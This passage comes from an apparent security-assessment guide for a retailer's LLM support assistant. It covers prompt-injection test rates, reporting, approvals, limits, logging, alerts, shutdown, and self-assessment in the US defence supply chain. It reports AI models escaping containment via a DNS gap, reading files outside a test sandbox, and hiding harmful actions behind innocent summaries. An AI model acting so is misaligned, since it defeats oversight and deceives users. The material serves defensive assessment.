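Results also change when the benchmark changes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Opus 5 on an earlier version of the Gray Swan test. In September, the same model scored 4.8%, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report. The added attacks probably explain most of the increase, though the mix of scenarios also changed.

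The tools connected to a model matter at least as much. After 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it called tools. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, showed a wider gap. VentureBeat reported that it resisted all 200 attempts in one coding environment, but that attacks through a graphical interface had succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. The retailer's assistant calls tools, so the most relevant figure for Fable 5.1 is 0.0%, although that result came from different tools and a model that had not been fine-tuned on support tickets.

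### What a test report has to state

ETSI's standard requires system operators to test a system before deployment, with support from the developer, but it doesn't specify a number of attempts or a pass mark, so the assessor has to ask for both.

A report should give the number of attempts and define what counts as one. In the Gray Swan competition, people made 271,588 attempts but submitted only 67,634 for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of those submitted. The number of attempts matters even when every attack fails. If the true success rate were 1%, 300 independent attempts would still all fail about 5% of the time, so a tester needs roughly 300 failures to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%, and 20 would be far too few.

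Stronger claims soon become impractical to support by testing. To keep an attacker's chance of success below 5% over 200 attempts, the retailer would need the success rate per attempt to be below about 1 in 3,900. Showing this with the same confidence would take around 11,700 failed attacks in a row, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack that the testers tried.

The report should also state whether the testers adapted their attacks to the system or replayed a fixed set and, if the set was fixed, which models the attacks were developed against. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* found that attacks developed against more robust models often worked on less robust ones, but not the other way round. Attacks developed against a less robust model are therefore a poor test of a more robust one.

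The report should list the connected tools, their permissions, the safeguards and the exact model version. A test of the model alone leaves out the order lookup and the refund function, where the retailer could lose money. The test environment should contain the same tools as the real one, with invented customers and a payment account that can't move real money. It needs its own passwords and keys, and nothing in it should be able to reach the live systems. Neither the testers nor the model must be able to break this separation. Anthropic reports that during outside testing, Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer safeguards, exploited a flaw to read files outside its test environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

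Finally, the team should set the pass mark before the test, or it will be tempted to accept whatever result it gets. The retailer needs a separate mark for each harm. It should not accept any case where the assistant reveals another customer's order, since ordinary code can prevent that completely. It might accept wrongful refunds in up to 2% of attempts if other controls limit the loss.

A useful report for the retailer might read: "Four testers made 900 attempts on version 12 of the assistant, with all its tools connected to a copy of the order database. They saw its replies and adapted their attacks. None obtained another customer's order. Eleven obtained a refund that was not due, each for less than $100." This system passes, at 0 and 1.2%, and the reader can see what the testers did and decide whether to believe it. (Whether the testers should come from outside the company is a separate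 question.)

### Human approval and secure defaults

Some attacks will succeed, so the retailer has to limit what they can achieve, for example by requiring human approval. Based on the design-stage figures, reviewing every refund would cost more than it saved, so staff should review only large or unusual ones. Singapore's governance framework for agents, as Inside Privacy summarises it, recommends requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and considering how to present the request to the approver.

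An attacker who controls the assistant can also control how it explains its actions to the reviewer. Many of the successful attacks in the Gray Swan competition made the agent do something harmful and then give the user an innocent account of it. If the reviewer sees only the assistant's summary, "Customer received a broken vase, refund recommended", the attacker may have supplied the only evidence for the decision. The screen should show the order, the customer's previous refunds and any photograph directly from the retailer's systems, with the assistant's summary marked as unverified.

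Reviewers also get tired, and someone who has approved 150 honest requests in a row will probably approve the next one without reading it carefully. Where an organisation relies on human oversight to control a risk, ETSI requires technical measures to support that oversight and requires the organisation to verify those measures. The retailer could add a few invented bad requests to the queue each month and count how many staff approve. If they approve most of them, the retailer shouldn't treat approval as a control.

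Secure defaults protect the system when nobody makes a decision. A newly connected tool should start with no permissions, and new supplier features should stay off until somebody at the retailer has assessed them. If the program that checks refunds stops responding, the system should block refunds. Many engineers would let them through instead, because blocked refunds annoy customers immediately, while a missing check may go unnoticed for months. An assessor can check what happens by switching off the checking program in the test environment and requesting a refund.

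ETSI also requires threat modelling to cover risks that arise when someone adds or changes a setting. This is worth enforcing for small changes, such as raising the automatic refund limit from $100 to $500 before Christmas, because a manager can make them in seconds without thinking of them as security decisions.

### Availability: limits, caps and a fallback

A rate limit restricts how often one user can do something. The assistant's limits should cover the number of conversations, the length of messages and, to stop long loops, the number of tool calls in a conversation.

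Suppose the retailer pays its supplier 3 cents for a normal conversation and has 2,000 a day, for a daily total of $60. A script that started 50,000 long conversations at 40 cents each would cost the retailer $20,000. A spending cap of $300 a day would prevent that bill, but once the attacker reached it, the assistant would stop working for everyone. The retailer therefore also needs a limit on each account. With 20 conversations per account per day, one account could cost at most $8, and an attacker would need about 30 accounts to use up the $240 that honest customers leave unspent.

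Refunds need their own limits in case a trick for getting wrongful ones spreads. With a cap of $3,000 a day on automatic refunds, the retailer could lose at most $9,000 over a three-day weekend, and someone should have noticed the problem by then. If each account can make only five automatic requests a month, an attacker who wants 200 attempts in a month needs 40 accounts, each with a genuine order. The account limit reduces the number of attempts in the formula, though it doesn't make the model more resistant.

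Attackers can use a cap to disrupt the service. If fraudsters use up the $3,000 by nine in the morning, honest customers will get no refunds for the rest of the day. Once the cap is reached, requests should therefore go to staff instead of being refused. The retailer should also receive an alert well before then, perhaps at half the limit.

The fallback is whatever customers use when the assistant is unavailable. It could be a tracking page without a language model for order questions, and a form that staff answer within two days for refunds. The retailer should test the fallback before launch by switching the assistant off during a busy hour, since a phone line with two staff is unlikely to cope with 2,000 conversations a day. If the fallback is another language model, it needs the same permissions and its own tests.

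### What the supplier does and what its customer does

A supplier and its customer can each assume that the other is dealing with prompt injection. A sensible rule is that whoever can change something is responsible for protecting it. For the retailer, this gives roughly the following division:

| Matter | Model supplier | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | Trains the base model to resist them and publishes test results | Tests the fine-tuned assistant with its own tools |
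| Orders and refunds | Has no part in deciding access | Decides what each tool can read, change and spend |
| Conversations | Protects the copies on its servers | Sends no more data than necessary and protects its own logs |
| Overload | Keeps the model running and limits abuse of its interface | Limits each customer and provides the fallback |
| Weaknesses with no fix | Tells the retailer | Updates its threat model and tells users |

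The last row is a firm requirement in ETSI's standard. Developers "shall" tell system operators about threats that they can't resolve, and operators "shall" pass this information on to end-users. No supplier can currently resolve the threat of prompt injection, and according to The Decoder, OpenAI has admitted that it may never be fully solved. A supplier that lists no unresolved threats has probably not looked hard enough.

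The division of responsibility depends heavily on the product. Microsoft ran all of Copilot, so only Microsoft could fix the EchoLeak flaw, and its customers didn't have to do anything. They could still have reduced the possible damage beforehand by limiting which documents Copilot could read. The retailer assembled its assistant itself, so it would have to find and fix a similar flaw in the way its website displays answers.

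The retailer has extra work because it fine-tuned the model. Fine-tuning can change how a model responds to injected instructions, and the supplier's published rates are for the original model. The supplier may also switch models for some requests. In Gray Swan's tests, Anthropic's safeguards sent 23% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8. This didn't make the attacks more successful, but the retailer should ask whether its supplier does something similar and, if so, test the assistant with switching in place.

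A buyer should also read the tables in the supplier's report, not only the summary, and compare them with those for the previous version. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for reporting quietly, under a reassuring headline, that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. Anthropic did publish the figures, and a retailer about to move to a new model could find such a decline in a few minutes. It would then have good reason to keep automatic refunds switched off until it had repeated its own tests.

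## What to ask about logs, incidents, updates and retirement in operation

Tests before launch only cover the assistant as it was at the time. After launch, customers ask new things, the supplier updates the model and attackers try tricks the testers never thought of. Once the assistant is in operation, an assessor mostly wants to know how soon staff would notice a problem, how quickly they could stop it and whether anyone would repeat the assessment after a change.

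### What to log

ETSI requires system operators to keep logs but doesn't list what they should contain. For a language model with tools, five kinds of record seem essential:

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Prompts, meaning everything the model received | Whether an instruction came from the customer or from a delivery note |
| Outputs | What the customer saw, and whether it included somebody else's data |
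| Tool calls, including those that ordinary code refused | Which orders the assistant read and what it paid |
| Model version | Whether the trouble began with an update |
| Configuration changes, with the name of whoever made them | Whether someone edited the system prompt or raised a limit beforehand |

Logs need to cover more than the chat transcript, because an injected delivery note never appears in it. One threat in Microsoft's framework is an incident in which investigators can't find the model involved. The framework's remedy is to give the model a new version number every time a team trains it. The retailer should also record the supplier's version number.

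ETSI recommends, but does not require, a log of changes to system prompts and other settings. The retailer should treat this log as compulsory. If a manager raises the refund limit on Friday and payouts double on Saturday, the security team could find the change in the log instead of spending the weekend looking for an attacker.

An assessor can check all this by picking one refund from last month and asking staff for the customer's message, the model's input, the request it generated, the version that was running and the limits that applied. If staff need three days to gather this, they will need at least as long during an attack.

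### Who reads the logs

Logs of customers' conversations are a target for theft because people type addresses, card numbers and sometimes medical details into support chats. A retailer that removed these details from its training data may be collecting them again in logs that many of its engineers can open.

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) includes an example close to the retailer's case, an invented company whose assistant summarises support tickets and drafts replies. Every week, and whenever a new version goes live, a program scans the outputs and logs for names, email addresses and phone numbers. The system passes if the program finds personal data in at most 0.5% of entries. The company chose 0.5% rather than zero because such scanners raise false alarms.

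That threshold is loose. With 2,000 conversations a day and one log entry for each, the retailer could pass with ten entries a day containing personal data, or 3,650 a year. The real number could be higher, because the scanner counts only the personal data it recognises. It would be safer to replace personal details before storing each entry, use the scanner to check the replacement program, and review every entry it flags.

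The retailer also has to decide how long to keep the logs. A backdoor may stay hidden for months, which is a reason to keep them longer, but each extra month of logs is more data that a thief could steal. One compromise is to delete conversation text after 90 days and keep the tool calls, version numbers and configuration changes for two years, since those contain much less personal data.

Few people need the full text of logged conversations, and the system should record each time anyone opens one. A named security analyst should read the alerts, and a deputy should cover holidays. Neither the assistant nor the engineers who maintain it should be able to edit or delete log entries. If the analyst uses another language model to summarise the logs, that model shouldn't have any tools, because it will read whatever attackers wrote.

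### Attack, drift and ordinary error

A rise in wrongful refunds could have several causes. Someone may be attacking the assistant. Customers' messages may have changed so much that the model no longer handles them well, which engineers call drift. Or the model may be making mistakes, as it did in testing.

Engineers often measure drift with the Population Stability Index, which ETSI uses in a second example. They sort the data into categories and compare each category's share in the training data with its recent share:

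PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose 60% of the retailer's old tickets concerned deliveries, 30% refunds and 10% other matters, and this week the shares are 35%, 55% and 10%. The index is

(−0.25 × ln(0.35 ÷ 0.60)) + (0.25 × ln(0.55 ÷ 0.30)) + 0 ≈ 0.13 + 0.15 ≈ 0.29.

ETSI cites a common rule that treats a value under 0.1 as stable and one over 0.25 as major drift. The company in the example sends an alert when the value exceeds 0.20.

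So the retailer knows that something has changed, but can't tell from the index whether a supplier shipped a batch of cracked vases or a refund trick is spreading on a forum. The index is also nearly useless for detecting a small attack, because ten malicious sessions among 100,000 would shift a category's share by at most a hundredth of a percentage point and leave the index close to zero.

Staff have to look at the conversations to tell the causes apart. Drift usually affects many unrelated customers and follows some change in the world. Ordinary errors tend to occur with ordinary messages, and often start on the day of an update. Attackers are more likely to repeat a request in slightly different words after a refusal, or to use the same odd phrase from several accounts, and they gain from the result. Staff can also replay the conversations on the previous version. If it handles them correctly,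 the update probably caused the problem. None of these signs is conclusive, since an attacker may exploit an ordinary error, so staff should limit the losses before they settle on a cause.

### The arithmetic of alerts

Now suppose that a larger service has 100,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Both figures sound good. Each day the detector produces

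- 10 × 0.90 = 9 true alerts
- 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false alerts.

Only 9 alerts in 1,009, or about 0.9%, are real. At three minutes each, checking them all would take 50 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than six people. After a week of this, most people would close alerts without reading them.

A detector that caught every attack would barely help, because it would add only one true alert and leave the 1,000 false ones. For half the alerts to be real, the service would have to cut its false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.009%, or one honest session in 11,000. The retailer has only 2,000 sessions a day. With the same detector and the same share of attackers, its analyst would see 20 false alerts a day and a real one every five or six days.

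Combining signals works better than tuning the detector. If 2% of honest sessions involve a refund request, and staff check only flagged sessions that include one, the 1,000 false alerts fall to about 20. The real figure would probably be higher, because angry customers who want refunds write the kind of message that detectors flag. This rule would miss attackers who want data, so the service needs a second rule to catch them. Refusals in the tool log are a good signal for that rule, because an honest customer has little reason to make the assistant request a stranger's order five times.

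The detector's accuracy also limits what it can do on its own. If it locked every flagged account, it would shut out 1,000 honest customers a day. A wrong flag does much less harm if it only sends the customer's refund request to staff.

An assessor should ask how many alerts arrived last week, how many somebody opened, how long it took to open them and how many were real. Asking only "Do you monitor?" reveals little, because a company with 1,000 unread alerts can truthfully answer yes. If the company says its detector catches 90% of attacks, the assessor should ask how it knows. Live traffic can't provide that figure, because nobody counts the attacks that go unnoticed. The company has to run known attacks from test accounts and see how many raise an alert.

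### Stopping the system

An alert achieves little if nobody can act on it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* describes how, in September 2026, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS (the system that turns website names into network addresses) and got out of its restricted training environment. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

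OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, its second pause in a few months. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the first escape had proved insufficient. A company with a shutdown mechanism and recently improved defences would have done well on most checklists, so an assessor should ask when somebody last used the mechanism on a running system.

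OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, a figure others can compare with their own. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, includes this system in a wider set of safeguards. Each time a job asks the model for more output, the software checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if someone has ordered it to stop. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the delay to a cache, a temporary copy of the permissions that takes a moment to update. If the control system breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the control system works again.

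The 35 seconds start when someone decides to stop the job, not when the attack begins. In September, even an instant shutdown would have left the model running until monitoring raised the alarm. The figure is OpenAI's own and applies to research jobs, not to its public services. It is still a much more useful answer than "we have a kill switch", because an assessor can ask for a demonstration and time it.

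Without the retailer's $3,000 daily cap, a script that obtained a $100 refund every two seconds would get about 17 refunds in 35 seconds and 4,500, worth $450,000, in two and a half hours. The cap would stop it after 30 refunds, or one minute, even if everyone were asleep. The speed of the shutdown matters more for leaked addresses, because the retailer can't get them back.

Someone on duty must have the authority to stop the assistant without asking a director first. People hesitate to switch off a popular service on a suspicion, so the plan should state that a mistaken stop won't count against them. At 2,000 conversations a day, an unnecessary hour offline does little harm, since it sends about 80 customers to the fallback. The person on duty should also be able to switch off refunds alone and leave the order lookup running.

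### Recovery and notification

After stopping the assistant, staff should save the logs and a copy of its current state before changing anything. They then need a known good version to restore. This should include the weights, from protected backups made in the training phase, along with the system prompt, tool permissions and retrieval store. If the attack came through a planted delivery note, restoring only last month's weights would not remove the note. A retailer with a hosted model should also check that its supplier still offers the old version.

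The plan should say who tells whom, and how soon. Staff need a simple way to report trouble internally first. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a new internal process for this in September 2026, when it disclosed six more incidents. Outsiders also need a way to report problems. ETSI requires developers and operators to publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports, but only recommends that they help users during and after an incident, so a business customer should get this promise in the contract too.

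Unless its tool log shows whose orders the assistant disclosed, the retailer would have to notify every customer or guess which ones were affected. Privacy law may also set a deadline for telling the regulator, and the plan should state that deadline and name the person who must meet it.

ETSI requires organisations to test their incident plans, and Microsoft advises them to track response metrics when they do. The retailer could run an attack from a test account at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and record how long it takes for the alert to appear, a person to open it, the refunds to stop, staff to list the affected customers and the assistant to return to service. The first drill will probably go badly, so it is better to hold it before a real attack.

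### When to reopen the assessment

Four kinds of change should reopen the assessment, whatever the calendar says:

- A new model version may respond differently to injected instructions, so the retailer should repeat its attack tests.
- A new tool adds something an attacker can do. If the assistant gains the ability to change delivery addresses, it can send goods to a thief, and the retailer has to trace the data flows again.
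- A new data source adds people who can influence the model. Product reviews, for example, would let any stranger put text in front of it.
- More autonomy removes points at which someone or something checked the assistant's work. Letting it retry tools until the customer is satisfied is one example.

The list should also include any serious incident, and any newly published attack that might work on the system.

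Microsoft's schedule of repeating the assessment once or twice a year is easy to plan and catches slow changes that wouldn't trigger a reassessment, such as staff leaving. But a change that happens at a random time would go unassessed for an average of six months with yearly assessments, or three months with twice-yearly ones. If the supplier replaces its model every two months, a yearly assessment describes a model that customers use for only two months of the year.

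ETSI's recommendation that developers treat a major update as a new version deals with this better, since the update itself prompts the testing. But the recommendation isn't binding, and ETSI doesn't define "major". A team in a hurry can call almost any change minor, so the retailer should write down in advance which changes count as major. The four above would be a reasonable start. ETSI does require operators to tell end-users before updating a model, which the retailer can do only if its supplier gives it notice.

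OpenAI has proposed a stricter rule for its own training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Most reassessment rules let a system run until someone finds a problem, but this one would stop work until someone had made the case for continuing. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, and a retailer wouldn't need one to correct a typo in a prompt. But the retailer could sensibly apply the same default to new tools, keeping them off until someone signs the new assessment.

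### Continuous auditing

ETSI's specification on continuous auditing, published in January 2026, describes how to automate much of the reassessment. An organisation first lists the requirements that apply to its AI system, from laws, standards and its own policies. It then turns each requirement into something a program can measure, sets a threshold and decides how often to measure it. Programs collect the evidence, compare it with the thresholds and update a report on whether the system still conforms. If it doesn't, staff fix the problem and the next cycle shows whether the fix worked. A cycle starts on a schedule, after an update, or in response to an event such as drift or a security anomaly, and the checks run every time a new model goes live.

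Some of the retailer's rules fit this well. For "The assistant never shows a customer somebody else's order", the retailer can count the lookups each day in which the order's account number differs from the login, with a threshold of zero. "The assistant resists prompt injection" fits badly because a program can replay last year's attacks each night, but passing is little evidence that the assistant would resist a new one.

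ETSI gives no prices, but it lists the prerequisites an organisation has to fund: monitoring infrastructure, secure storage for the results, staff who can turn legal language into measurements, AI training for everyone involved, and a named owner for each system with the authority to spend money on it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a manual reassessment takes 10 working days, while the automated version takes 60 days to set up and 15 days a year to run. With six model updates a year, the manual method takes 60 days annually, so automation starts to save time overall during the second year. With only one update a year, automation always takes more time than the manual method. A company with several similar systems will generally gain more from automation, because it can reuse much of the setup.

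The method also has a gap, because ETSI leaves accepted risks out of the assessment. The retailer's director accepted the remaining risk of a leak because it was estimated at 2% a year. If nobody measures anything related to that risk, nobody will notice when the estimate is no longer accurate, so the retailer should keep measuring the risks it has accepted. A failed check also changes the status in a report but doesn't necessarily switch anything off. In ETSI's drift example, the model fails, and the company gives itself eight days to retrain it.

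A small version is probably enough for a single assistant. The retailer could automate five or six checks that have clear thresholds, reopen the assessment after any of the four changes, and have people review the whole system once a year.

### Retirement

ETSI requires an operator shutting down a system to involve the people responsible for the data and to securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. It doesn't mention access keys by name, but the retailer should start with them, because anyone who has a forgotten key to the refund function can still pay out money. Staff should cancel the assistant's database account, its key for the payment provider and its key for the model supplier, then try each one to confirm it no longer works. They should do the same for the old version's access after an update, since an old version that still runs with its tools connected gives attackers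 a weaker target.

The retailer next has to find the copies of the data and the model in backups, test environments, analytics services and engineers' laptops. The inventory from the design stage should list most of them. The fine-tuned weights need the same care as the tickets because they may contain memorised ticket text. If the supplier hosts the fine-tuned model, the retailer can ask for written confirmation of deletion but can't check it. Destroying every copy of the key to an encrypted archive makes its contents unreadable and is often easier than finding each file.

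The retailer may have to keep some records for customer disputes, tax or an open investigation. Each record needs an owner and a deletion date. The archive of conversations is the most tempting to keep, because it would be convenient training data for the next assistant. ETSI warns that such reuse can pass security problems from one system to another, so the retailer should check any conversations it reuses as it did the original tickets.

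## Checking whether the answers are true

The director who signs off on the retailer's remaining risks will probably never read the code that handles refunds. The director gets a checklist with "yes" beside most of the questions and has to decide how much of it to believe. A buyer reading a supplier's answers has the same problem and less power to demand more information.

### Four meanings of "yes"

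A "yes" can mean that the company has a policy, that somebody has installed a control, that the control covers every relevant system, or that it works under attack. The person answering may honestly mean that a policy exists, while the reader assumes that the control works under attack. The table lists the evidence that would support each claim about the retailer's assistant.

| Question | A policy exists | The control is installed | It covers every relevant system | It works under attack |
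|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you limit access to orders? | A dated access policy | The permissions of the assistant's database account | An export from the database of every account that can read orders | A report of failed attempts to read another customer's order |
| Do you protect against prompt injection? | A design rule that treats customers' text as untrusted | The refund check in the live code | A data-flow trace that reaches every tool | A test with adapted attacks and a stated number of attempts |
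| Is the training data from trusted sources? | A rule on sources | A register of sources for the current dataset | A match between every ticket and an entry in the register | The number of planted test tickets that reached the training set |
| Do you log what the assistant does? | A logging policy | An entry from yesterday | A log entry for one refund from each channel | A drill in which staff reconstruct a staged attack |
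| Can you stop the assistant? | An incident plan | A working switch | A list of running copies, including old versions | Timings from an unannounced drill |

Evidence for one claim often doesn't support another. A screenshot of the assistant's permissions shows that its account was restricted when the screenshot was taken, but not whether the sales team's reporting tool can read the same orders through another account. Claims about coverage are usually the hardest to support, because the company needs a complete list of its systems to compare against. A list exported from the database is much better than one typed from memory.

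A control's coverage is also separate from its strength under attack. The refund check might stop every attack on the website while the phone app pays refunds without any check. A control can also be in place everywhere and still fail, as Microsoft's filter for injected instructions did against EchoLeak.

Insurers ask similar questions before they sell cyber insurance, and a customer that inaccurately answers "yes" can lose its cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had said that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. According to Travelers, the company used it only to protect its firewall, not the server that the attackers reached. The company agreed to give up the policy.

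A checklist is easier to interpret if it defines its answers. In MTSI's *Adaptive AI Risk & Assurance Framework Assessment Checklist*, a template for assessors of AI systems, "yes" means that a control is fully implemented and effective. Assessors can also answer "partial" or, if they justify it, "not applicable". For each item, they record evidence such as configuration files, logs or test results. MTSI warns that a written policy is often insufficient if nobody champions it.

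This is a clear improvement on a bare yes or no, although "fully implemented and effective" still combines several claims in one letter. The template also needs checking, because for several questions MTSI cites PS-3 from NIST's catalogue of controls as "Privacy Planning", but PS-3 is the control for screening personnel.

### Self-scores in the US defence supply chain

The US defence supply chain offers the best-documented comparison of self-assessment with outside checks. The Department of Defense relies on about 200,000 companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Since 2016 the department has required contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information to meet 110 security requirements from NIST SP 800-171. The deadline was the end of 2017, according to slides by DIBCAC (2020), the department's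 team of cybersecurity assessors. For several years the department mostly took contractors' word that they had complied.

In 2019 the DoD Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, selected 26 of 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million and examined the controls at nine of them. It found that contractors did not apply the requirements consistently. The sample was too small to give a failure rate for the whole industry, and the inspectors didn't choose it statistically. The finding still led the department to start work on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme meant to replace what it called "self-attestation".

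The department also began to collect scores. A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts 5, 3 or 1 for each unmet requirement, depending on its importance. The lowest possible score is −203. A company that fails three 5-point requirements, two 3-point ones and four 1-point ones therefore scores

110 − (3 × 5) − (2 × 3) − (4 × 1) = 85.

Under the Department of Defense's final rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), a company needs at least 88 points, which is 80% of the maximum, to get conditional status, so the company with 85 points falls short. A company that gets conditional status has 180 days to fix the remaining gaps and pass a second assessment.

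Fixing one of the 5-point gaps would raise the company's score to 90, but it still wouldn't qualify for conditional status, because the rule also limits which gaps a company may leave for later. With one exception for encryption, only 1-point requirements can be deferred, and a few of those can't be. A company with 22 permitted 1-point gaps gets conditional status with a score of 88, while a company that scores 105 is refused if its only gap is a 5-point requirement. Anyone who receives a total score should therefore ask which requirements the company failed.

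The method gives almost no credit for partial work. If a company logs users' activity on most but not all of its systems, it loses as many points as if it logged nothing. The exceptions are multi-factor authentication and encryption, where a company that has done part of the work can lose 3 points instead of 5. This strict scoring could produce a large gap between self-scores and audits without any dishonesty, because the company's engineer answers whether the control is installed, while the assessor checks whether it covers every system.

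### What the government assessors found

John Ellis of the Defense Contract Management Agency, which runs DIBCAC, told Federal News Network that only 25% of companies in about 300 government assessments met all 110 requirements. Extrapolating this to the whole supply chain, as Ellis suggested, is risky because DIBCAC gives priority to contractors on critical programmes and to those linked to threats or incidents. It's hard to say whether the average contractor would do better or worse.

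The 25% also doesn't measure how much contractors exaggerate, because some of the other 75% may have reported their gaps honestly. To measure exaggeration, someone would have to compare each company's own score with an assessor's score for the same systems at about the same time.

A fraud case made public both a contractor's own security score and an outside assessor's. *What your SPRS score actually means in 2026* (Singh, 2026) says that MORSECORP reported a score of 104, an outside assessment gave −142, and the company paid $4.6 million in a 2025 settlement. Of the 313 points a company can lose, MORSECORP's reported score implied a loss of 6, while the assessor deducted 252, or about 80%. A gap this large is probably close to the worst case, since an ordinary error of ten points would be much less likely to end in a settlement.

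Surveys provide broader but weaker evidence. MeriTalk (2026) reported that the average self-score in a survey of 302 contractors rose from 33 in 2025 to 51 in 2026. Only 65% of those who had submitted a score were extremely or very confident in it, down from 89% in 2025 and 94% in 2024. CyberSheath, which paid for the survey, sells compliance services and stands to gain when contractors doubt their scores. Confidence may have fallen because contractors began to check their answers more carefully as outside audits approached, which would be a good sign.

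Kiteworks' *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps* found that 96% of contractors were confident their score would survive scrutiny, but only 29% had both a current score on file and a cloud platform authorised for federal use. Kiteworks sells a platform for exchanging sensitive data, and having such a platform is poor evidence that a score is right. The gap between 96% and 65% in two surveys from the same year also suggests that the wording of the question matters a great deal.

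In the CyberSheath survey, 63% of contractors who had undergone an outside assessment said they passed on the first attempt. Nearly all had paid for help preparing, yet more than a third did not pass the first time, though they presumably expected to.

### The move to certificates, and the pause

The Department of Defense had already acknowledged that its scores varied in reliability. Under its *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020), a self-assessment earns "low" confidence because the contractor generates its own score. A review of the contractor's documents by government staff earns "medium". For the highest level, assessors watch the contractor's staff use the controls to confirm that they are in place. In terms of the four claims, document review mostly confirms policies, and watching someone use a control shows that it is installed and perhaps how far it extends. Even a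 verified score of 110 doesn't show that the controls would stop a skilled attacker.

CMMC links the type of check to the sensitivity of the information. At Level 1, companies assess themselves every year against 15 basic requirements. At Level 2, 110 requirements apply. Some companies assess themselves every three years, but those with defence-related information need an assessment by an accredited private firm. At Level 3, government assessors check 24 further requirements. Companies at every level also have to affirm each year that they still comply.

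Outside assessors were scarce. By December 2025 there were 92 authorised firms, and the department expected 4,452 outside assessments in the programme's fourth year. That would be about 48 per firm, or nearly one a week. GAO criticised the department for not planning how to deal with a shortage.

The department started with self-assessments in November 2025 and planned to phase in outside assessments from 10 November 2026. On 13 July 2026 it suspended that second phase, including the government certifications at Level 3, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026). Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, blamed the suspension on "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses, in Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. By late October a task force had outlined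 short- and medium-term reforms, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The suspension was still in force when Agency, a compliance company, checked on 2 November.

The cost argument is weaker than it looks. The department cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that can assess itself. If the two groups are otherwise similar, removing the outside assessment leaves about two-thirds of the cost. Most of the money probably goes on the security work and paperwork, which contractors still have to do.

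For now, legal liability partly substitutes for the missing audits. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* warns that contractors who submit inaccurate scores still risk penalties under the False Claims Act, which the government uses to recover money from those who defraud it. The DoD Office of Inspector General supported five investigations into suspected false attestations in 2022 and 2023, few for a supply chain of this size. Government-led checks also continue.

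A check only helps if someone acts on the result. Holland & Knight's *Department of Defense Issues Report Critical of Contractor Cybersecurity Compliance* (2023) noted that some of the inspectors' recommendations had been outstanding for more than 1,500 days. The recommendations covered measures as basic as strong passwords and locking a computer after three failed logins.

### How far assessors agree

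An outside assessment is also a judgement, and another assessor might have reached a different one. There is little published evidence on how often this happens. The Cyber AB, which accredits CMMC's private assessors, told the department that it supports reducing "inconsistent conformity interpretations". This implies that assessors read the same requirements differently, but the Cyber AB did not say how often.

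The department also could not be sure that every assessor was qualified. In 2025 the DoD Office of Inspector General reported that the department had no process for verifying that The Cyber AB authorised only firms that met all the requirements.

Agreement is easy to overstate when most answers are "yes". Suppose two assessors each examine the same company against 110 requirements and each finds 11 failures, but only 4 of these are the same. They disagree on 14 requirements and agree on 96, so they could report 87% agreement. But if each had picked 11 failures at random, they would still be expected to agree about 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for this, is

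(0.873 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.29,

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The company would get two quite different lists of things to fix.

A large buyer could measure this by having two people assess the same few suppliers separately, then comparing their lists of failures. The retailer could do the same with ten questions and two engineers. Where the two assessors disagree, the question is probably ambiguous, and rewriting it may help more than hiring a third.

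### The checks available for AI

Nothing as thorough as CMMC exists yet for the security of AI systems. ETSI's specification for checking a system against its standard, TS 104 216, was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Without an agreed method, two suppliers could both claim "ETSI conformity" after doing very different amounts of work. A buyer should therefore ask which document the supplier used, whether it was a draft, and who did the checking.

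The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has a public registry with two levels for AI. At Level 1, suppliers answer a questionnaire about their own controls and publish the answers. Level 2 also involves outside certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI.

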